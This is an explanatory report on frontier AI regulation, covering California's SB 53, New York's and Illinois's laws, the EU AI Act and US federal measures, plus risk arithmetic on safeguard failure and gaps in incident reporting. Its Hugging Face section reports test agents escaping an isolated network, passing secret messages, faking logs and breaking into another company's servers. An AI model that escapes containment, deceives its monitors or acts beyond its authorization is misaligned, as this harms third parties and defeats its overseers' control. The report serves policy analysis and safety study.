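# Can Regulation Reliably Prevent Misuse of Frontier AI, and What Would a Backup Plan Contain?

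## What frontier AI regulation is meant to prevent

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, government orders and voluntary commitments that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. It is meant to prevent very large-scale harm, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California adopted its own law a month later, and New York and Illinois followed. The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a Washington debate about one.

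### Frontier AI, misuse and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model learns from a very broad body of text and other data, and people can use it for many tasks, including programming and chemistry. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defines a frontier model as a highly capable one that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition uses "could" so that duties begin before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. It excludes narrow tools, even alarming ones. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it returned more than 40,000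 candidates. Anyone who builds such a tool to cause harm shows a clear intention, so more targeted law can deal with it.

A legislature needs a measurable definition of the models it wants to regulate. California's *SB 53* (2025) uses a compute threshold, defining a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned the same number in 2023 as a level perhaps beyond any model of the day, and they warned that good data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance.

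Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. In a cyber case, a criminal who could not write the attack himself uses a model to find a weakness in a hospital's network, then locks the patient records and demands a ransom. In a biological case, someone with no laboratory training gets expert-level guidance from a model and uses it to make a weapon. In a loss of control, an AI system takes significant harmful actions that nobody instructed. The damage might look the same as in misuse, but no person intended it. A legal review on Mondaq gives the example of swarms of misaligned AI agents, and connects this risk with the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

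SB 53 covers both, and defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition fits the biological example better than the cyber one, because a hacker who directs the model at every step is supplying human oversight, so his attack may fall outside the definition however much damage it does. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

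### The chain from developer to harm

Regulation can act at each step that leads to misuse. A developer trains a model, adds safeguards and gives people access to it. Then one of those people intends harm and manages to carry it out with the model's help.

Most of the new law applies to the developer. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. It also protects employees who report dangers. For the model itself, the framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous abilities and how it guards the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer.

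Safeguards are technical or procedural barriers that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Examples include training the model to refuse and filtering its answers. SB 53 doesn't require any particular safeguard, but a developer must describe the measures it applies and how it uses outside parties to assess whether they work.

The access link is where a developer decides who may use the model, and when. California requires the developer to publish a transparency report no later than the model's release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order allows a developer to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and to work with officials to choose those partners.

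Ordinary criminal law applies to the user. The same order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Once harm is under way, only reporting and repair remain. California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The executive order adds a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes patches, which are useful regardless of which model an attacker used.

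Some routes to harm skip the middle of this chain. A developer may release an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are published, so that anyone with the hardware can run it and alter it, including its safeguards. Someone who steals a model can do the same. In either case, rules about access and safeguards then have little effect.

### The original case for special rules

Anderljung and colleagues set out three problems that, in their view, made frontier models unlike other software and justified rules of their own.

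They called the first the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear quite suddenly. Their examples, all harmless, are modular arithmetic, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Farsi. A developer cannot test for every task that a general-purpose model might be good at. Abilities also grow after release, when customers fine-tune the model on new data, connect it to a search engine or other tools, or discover that it does better when told to reason step by step. The paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are. But improvement after release is enough to make testing before release incomplete, so the argument doesn't depend much on suddenness.

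The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably make a model refuse harmful requests. Users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that defeat its training. A better filter would not fully solve this, because the harm in a request often depends on facts the developer never sees. For example, a request to find flaws in a piece of software could come from someone defending it or someone planning to attack it. Nearly every restriction on bad uses therefore hinders some good ones, which the paper calls a misuse-use tradeoff.

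Regulation is also meant to prevent proliferation, the spread of capabilities that occurs when a developer publishes a model, a competitor reproduces it, or somebody steals it. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, so far more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites in violation of the terms. An outside group took about two years to reproduce and publish a system comparable to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. These cases may not be typical, and some were benign, but they show that a developer's lead can be short.

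These problems make each other worse. If a dangerous ability comes to light only after the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. Rules for particular sectors, such as banking or policing, don't help much, because the criminals and hostile states who might exploit the ability are not regulated firms. The paper concludes that regulation must cover a model's whole life, from training to the period after release.

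They did not think the models of 2023 had yet reached the level of danger they described. But by July 2026 the US government had required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model that showed advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The rules as of December 2026

The 2023 paper proposed three building blocks: safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to ensure compliance, possibly including licences. Governments have made the most progress on giving regulators visibility. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do and to act consistently with those disclosures. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point because the technology changes faster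 than prescriptive rules can. No American measure in the table requires a licence, and the executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes one.

| Measure | Covers | Main requirements | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation (large developers only) |
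| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Closely similar thresholds | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Closely similar thresholds | As California, with reports within 72 hours and a yearly outside audit from 2028 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
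| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; for the strictest tier also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Government access up to 30 days before trusted partners | None | None |
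| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, internal checks, outside assessment, board committee | None named | None stated |

The three state laws share one template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This is partly by design. Governor Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 but objected that it lacked specificity, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York adds a dedicated office, funded by fees on developers,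 and a shorter reporting deadline, which is given in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

Sources differ on who punishes violations in New York. Government Technology reported that the Attorney General can bring civil actions, while AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, the source of the New York penalty figures, says the Department of Financial Services enforces the law. The audit is the main new feature of the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found nothing like it in the other two laws.

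Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws, but only through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The EU thresholds and fines in the table come from the AI Act as adopted in 2024. Unlike the American maximum fines, the EU maximum rises with a company's turnover. For a provider with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, it is €300 million.

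Executive Order 14409 lets the Director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. The test does not cover biological misuse. Officials discussed the resulting arrangements with leading AI companies at the White House in August and kept the rules private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

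The press uses two names for the agreement in the last row, which has caused some confusion. President Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* shows. He signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

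Each company that signed the accord promises to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent assessor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to write these steps into law later, in a passage quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no common test. An analysis by the Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might punish a company for breaking such a public promise. The analysis also finds that the accord contains no sanctions and does not bind companies that did not sign it.

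### Regulatory failure and contingency plans

Regulatory failure means that serious misuse happens despite the rules. It takes four forms.

- **Not covered.** The model or its developer falls outside the law. California's legislators foresaw this: the findings in SB 53 concede that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.
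- **Not enforced.** A company breaks a rule that applies to it, and nobody with the authority to act notices or does anything.
- **Evaded.** Someone whom a rule is meant to stop gets around it. A developer might conceal a training run, or a banned customer might come back under a false name.
- **Obeyed but ineffective.** The developer publishes its framework, follows it and files every report on time, and an attacker defeats the safeguards anyway.

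The right fix depends on which of these failures has happened. Higher fines do nothing when a company follows every rule and its safeguard still fails. Widening the definition of "frontier developer" helps little if nobody checks the developers it already covers.

A contingency plan, or plan B, is a set of measures prepared in case regulation fails. It would specify what evidence justifies emergency action and who may order a model offline, and it would include ways for society to withstand an attack that regulation didn't prevent. Parts of such a plan already exist. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they would respond to a critical safety incident, and the federal clearinghouse for software flaws could limit the damage from a cyberattack. SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and allows it to pass them on to other authorities,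 but it doesn't give the office the power to make a company withdraw the model involved.

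## How reliable prevention would have to be

No law or safeguard stops every attempt at misuse. How often prevention can acceptably fail depends on how many people try, how much damage one success would do, and how much risk a society will accept. Nobody has reliable figures for the number of serious attempts, so the calculation has to start from illustrative ones.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that people make n serious attempts a year to cause mass harm with a frontier model's help, and that each attempt succeeds with probability q. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent of each other, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success in the year is:

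1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If prevention stops 99% of attempts (q = 1%) and there are 100 attempts a year (n = 100), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. To hold that yearly chance to 1%, q must be about 1 in 10,000. When the yearly chance is small, it is close to n × q, so with ten times as many attempts, prevention must fail about a tenth as often to keep the chance the same.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (illustrative) | 10 attempts a year | 100 attempts a year | 1,000 attempts a year |
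|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A yearly chance of 1% may itself be too high for some harms, since it comes to nearly 10% over a decade.

The chance of at least one success is a sensible measure for a biological attack that could kill thousands of people, but less so for cybercrime, where attackers succeed every day. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) instead use expected harm: the number of attempts, times the probability of success, times the harm per success. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and ask how much AI would add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks expected harm down further, with nine models that separate AI's effect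 on the number of attackers from its effect on how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm follows. The separation matters because if AI doubled the number of attackers, expected harm would double even if a safeguard kept the success rate constant.

### Obstacles unrelated to AI

Most would-be attackers fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Someone with perfect instructions for a biological weapon still has to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent before the police find him. These obstacles seem to lower the reliability that safeguards need. The probability q is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards multiplied by the chance that he then completes everything else. If only 1 attacker in 100 could complete the rest, safeguards that fail 1% of the time would keep q at 1 in 10,000.

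However, the other obstacles weaken as models improve. Suppose that AI help raises the chance of completing the remaining steps from 1% to 10%, and that easier access raises the number of attempts from 100 to 300 a year. To keep the yearly chance of successful misuse at 1%, the safeguards would then have to stop all but about one in 3,000 attempts.

Long attacks are especially sensitive to this. Anterola and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its steps, each on the condition that the earlier ones succeeded. They cite a test range, a simulated corporate network, on which an attack takes 32 steps. If each step worked 90% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed about 72% of the time. (These percentages are illustrative, and success on a test range is not a direct measure of success against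 a real company.)

Using averages can also understate the risk from the most capable attackers. Suppose there are 100 attackers, and one is a capable group with a 50% chance of defeating the safeguards and, if it does, a 50% chance of completing the rest of the attack. The other 99 have no chance of doing either. The average chance of success is then 0.5% at each step, and multiplying those averages across 100 attackers gives a yearly risk of about 0.25%. The actual risk is 25%, because the same group is good at both steps. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't vary the step probabilities with the type of attacker.

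The argument from other obstacles is therefore stronger for biology, where much of the work is physical, than for cyberattacks, which someone can carry out almost entirely on a computer. But it's hard to say how much stronger. Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological misuse and found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

### Layers that fail together

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is very low for a single safeguard, so developers use several. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, run a filter over its answers and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. If each layer fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail together 0.1% of the time.

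The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the layers fail independently. A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats several supposedly separate protections. Engineers often represent it with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction of each layer's failures, called beta, comes from a cause that all the layers share. Suppose beta is a tenth. Each layer still fails 10% of the time, but 1 percentage point of that comes from the shared cause, which defeats all three layers together. The other 9 points are independent, so the chance of all three layers failing that way is 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, roughly ten times the 0.1% expected if all failures were independent.

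Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce the total to about 1.0%. Keeping the original three layers and cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce it to about 0.2%. When layers share a weakness, removing it is usually better than adding another layer.

AI governance has several plausible shared causes:

- **A flawed evaluation.** A developer tests whether its model can help with a biological weapon, an auditor reviews the test, and a regulator reads the audit. This looks like three checks, but if the test missed a dangerous ability, all three are wrong. The same could happen across companies that use the same tests. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), for instance, relied partly on public benchmarks of virology skills and weapons knowledge.
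- **A universal jailbreak.** This is a reusable way of defeating a model's safeguards across a whole category of harmful requests. It might get past both the model's training and the filter, particularly if the filter is a similar model with similar blind spots.
- **Stolen weights.** Theft removes the filter, the account monitoring and the threat of a ban all at once.
- **Competitive pressure.** Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses allowing them to judge their safeguards relative to competitors' practices. Anthropic's said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. One company's lapse could then weaken the protection at others.

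Aviation regulators put the burden of proof on whoever claims that failures are independent. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) tells aircraft designers to assume that further failures will follow the first on the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a developer adds up its layers and reports that an attempt would succeed only once in a million times. According to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, nobody should take a figure like that at face value, because it is the probability of disaster *given that the argument behind it is sound*. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

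P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

For the developer's claim, P(X | A) is one in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that attempts succeed 1% of the time if it is. The second term is then 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, and the first is negligible. Attempts would therefore succeed about a hundred times as often as claimed. Lowering the claimed rate to one in a billion would barely change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the possible flaw. A 1% success rate may also be too optimistic if the argument is flawed. At 50%, the overall figure would be about 1 in 200.

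A 1% chance of a flawed argument looks generous to the developer, given the error rates in other fields and how much younger the science of testing AI models is than medicine. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in calculation, in the model of the situation and in the underlying theory, any of which can make an argument fail.

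When a risk estimate is already close to zero, there is almost no room for it to be too high, so nearly any mistake means that the true risk is larger. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, the true risk might also be lower than the estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* gives an extreme example of a near-zero estimate, in which a physicist discussing the danger of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning is vastly greater than that.

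The correction matters for the very strong claims that a target like 1 in 10,000 would require. If a developer makes a more modest claim, such as that its filter fails 10% of the time, a small chance that its argument is flawed makes little difference.

Ord and colleagues also argue that the problem is not hopeless, even though no argument is certain. A second, independent argument helps because both are unlikely to be flawed at once. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1 time in 10,000. The second argument adds much less if it relies on the same evaluation as the first.

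### Safety targets in nuclear power and aviation

Some industries have had numerical safety targets for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the best-known aviation target and the British nuclear targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, gives the American nuclear targets.

| Industry | Event | Target |
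|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | A failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | No more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Severe damage to the reactor core | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | "Unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million |

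The aviation number comes from dividing a safety objective among the failures that could cause a fatal accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective is less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours from all of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 such failure conditions, each one's share is one accident per billion flight-hours.

Nobody can watch a single aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years, so engineers calculate its reliability from the failure rates of its parts. They can measure those rates because many aircraft use the same parts for years, designs change slowly, and a limited number of licensed operators keep records of faults. Regulators can also compare the number of accidents across a whole fleet with the overall objective.

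Nuclear power has less data. A hypothetical fleet of 400 reactors that exactly met the core-damage target would average one core-damage accident every 25 years. Partly for this reason, the NRC has been cautious about its own numbers. In 1990 its commissioners called the core-damage figure a useful benchmark for judging regulations, but decided the uncertainties were too large to make such targets licensing requirements. The agency's staff also spent years trying to define a "large release" precisely and gave up in 1993.

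The NRC's advisers also wanted a safeguard beyond prevention, so in 1980 they proposed separate limits for preventing a fuel melt and for containing one. They doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that large fuel melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures complicate the calculation. They later recommended that fewer than one core melt in ten should lead to a large release.

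AI developers have much less evidence. To show with 95% confidence that attempts succeed no more than 1 time in 10,000, a developer would need to see about 30,000 independent attempts fail in a row. At 100 real attempts a year, that would take 300 years, and developers replace their models long before then. Hired testers can make thousands of attempts quickly, but their results apply to real attackers only if the testers are as skilled and persistent. Records of real use may also omit successful attempts, since someone who gets past a safeguard has a strong reason to hide it.

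*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this contrast is only one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials, and risk managers often have to work with rough expert estimates. That is a good reason to estimate AI risks anyway, but it doesn't make a claimed risk of one in a million easier to check.

More fundamentally, attackers adapt. The formula for repeated attempts treats q as constant and each attempt as independent. If each try has a 0.1% chance of defeating a safeguard, someone who makes 100 independent tries has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. That is a reasonable approximation for worn-out valves, but a person who fails can try something else. Once he finds a method that works, he can share it, which raises everyone else's chances at the same time. Attackers can also choose the weakest target, so the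 average reliability of all frontier models may be a poor guide to the risk from the worst-protected one.

In its 1983 policy, the NRC left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of its numerical goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It promised to keep them very low by other means. The risk of AI misuse comes entirely from deliberate attacks, so AI regulators would need to measure the kind of risk that the NRC left out.

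### Numerical limits for AI misuse

California, New York and the EU have not set a maximum probability for catastrophic misuse. The two state laws define catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds for severity, but for probability they require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". In the EU, providers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to define measurable risk tiers in advance but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Defining the tiers in advance stops a company from quietly moving its limit just before a release, but the company can still choose a lax limit at the start.

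Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't specify how likely or how severe the harm would be. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 companies' safety frameworks and found that none expressed a risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for it. The study also found no measurable standard for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

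xAI did publish a number in the framework that it updated on 30 December 2025. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. This is a limit on how often a safeguard fails in a test, which is quite different from a limit on the chance of a catastrophe. It is also fairly weak against a persistent user. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would succeed about 64% of the time. A critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that the company hadn't said whether the limit applied when users were trying to jailbreak the model.

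xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, doesn't include the limit. The new version commits the company to estimating the probability and severity of each major risk and to applying acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but it doesn't give a figure for the acceptable risk or the margin.

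## Gaps in what the law covers and how it is enforced

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI had given these agents a cybersecurity test inside a network meant to be cut off from the internet, and they exploited a software flaw to get out. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack. They got into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

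OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. It had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

This was a loss of control, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It still matters for misuse because a criminal could direct the same hacking abilities at a chosen target. It also tested California's law less than a year after the governor signed it, at a company the law was clearly written for.

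The law did not produce an incident report. At a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had given access.

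On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under general law that long predates frontier AI. He claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a considerable number of people. He also claims that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. Bonta wants the court to order changes in the company's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

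OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed the case.

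### What California requires developers to report

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident". The text of the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognizes four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
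- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", provided that it does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The Hugging Face attack does not seem to fit any of the first three, since nobody reported a death, an injury or damage approaching $1 billion. It comes much closer to the fourth, because faking activity logs looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out deception, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack. The state's reading may still be right, because the law gives no measure of when catastrophic risk has "materially increased". A developer would therefore have had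 a reasonable argument for reporting the incident, but also an argument for not reporting it.

The definition is weaker still for misuse. Suppose a hostile government steals the weights of a model that can help build a biological weapon, and the developer finds out the next morning. Under SB 53, the developer does not have to report the theft until it leads to death or injury, by which time the thieves may have had the model for months. The July 2025 draft of the bill covered thefts that could lead to safety risks, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). An amendment on 5 September limited the duty to thefts that had already hurt someone.

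The law's 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers doesn't close this gap, because it also applies only to critical safety incidents. A theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't count as one, however dangerous the stolen model is.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report failed attempts at misuse. If the police arrest someone who used a model to plan a biological attack before he releases anything, no harm has materialized, so the developer has nothing to report under the law. Other laws may require a report, and a responsible company would probably make one anyway. The omission still matters because near misses usually far outnumber disasters, so investigators learn a lot from them.

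### Thresholds for computation and revenue

A company can also fall outside the main duties. California applies its full rules only to developers above its computation and revenue thresholds. In September 2025, the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies above both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company could raise $5 billion from investors, spend most of it on computing, and train one of the most capable models in the world before selling anything. It would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with facts such as the model's release date and the languages it supports, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or summarize its tests for catastrophic risk. The revenue threshold also applies to the previous calendar year, so a company that first passed $500 million in 2026 would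 not count as large until January 2027.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident has broken the law, but the clause provides no fine for doing so. The attorney general might try to use general law instead, as he has with OpenAI.

The computation threshold also leaves out some developers who build on larger models. It doesn't mention the computation that went into a larger model whose answers a developer used as training data. A smaller model trained this way may inherit much of the larger one's skill while its own training stays below 10²⁶ operations. The definition also requires that the developer itself used that much computing power, so someone who adapts another company's frontier model with a small amount of extra training is not a frontier developer, even if the extra training removes the safeguards.

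Legislators had reasons for choosing these thresholds, which are both fairly easy to check and keep paperwork away from small firms. The law asks California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to prefer ones that outsiders can verify. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Under the final version, only the legislature can change it. Legislation might take too long in a field where a new generation of models appears every few months.

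### Models in testing and internal use

Many duties in frontier AI law begin when a company puts a model on the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and one of them was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

SB 53 covers internal use of models better than its critics sometimes suggest. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The public cannot see these summaries, because the law exempts them from the state's public records act. The detailed transparency report isn't due until the developer makes the model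 available to outsiders, so a company could use a very capable model internally for a year without publishing one.

The gap is wider in Europe, according to one lawyer's reading of EU law. Huijts, who writes for the Platform Law Blog, argues that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models generally exclude internal research models and testing before market release, so the rules may not cover an incident in a controlled test environment. He thinks the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms and search engines to manage certain risks, would help little because an internal model is not part of the platform's service.

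Misuse is a danger before release because a model in testing may not have all its safeguards yet, and developers sometimes switch them off to measure what it can do. A malicious employee or an intruder in the company's network might then have access to a more dangerous version than any customer will get.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company's leaders had opposed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, in 2024. The new proposal closely matches the conduct in the Hugging Face attack, but it would do less about misuse because it concerns what models do by themselves and would not necessarily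 cover an outsider who steals one.

### Capability gained without a new model

As Anderljung and colleagues warned, a model's abilities can keep growing after training. The developer or a customer may connect it to new tools or wrap it in *scaffolding*, software that breaks a large task into steps and feeds the results of each step back to the model. A user can also use more computation when running the model, by letting it reason for longer or by starting many copies at once.

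The last of these can have a large effect. Suppose one run of a model has a 2% chance of finding an exploitable flaw in a company's network. If the runs are independent, 100 of them have an 87% chance of finding at least one. The extra runs don't change the model or the computation used to train it, which is the quantity the law measures. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents that shared messages, so a single agent's abilities would have been an incomplete guide to what the group could do.

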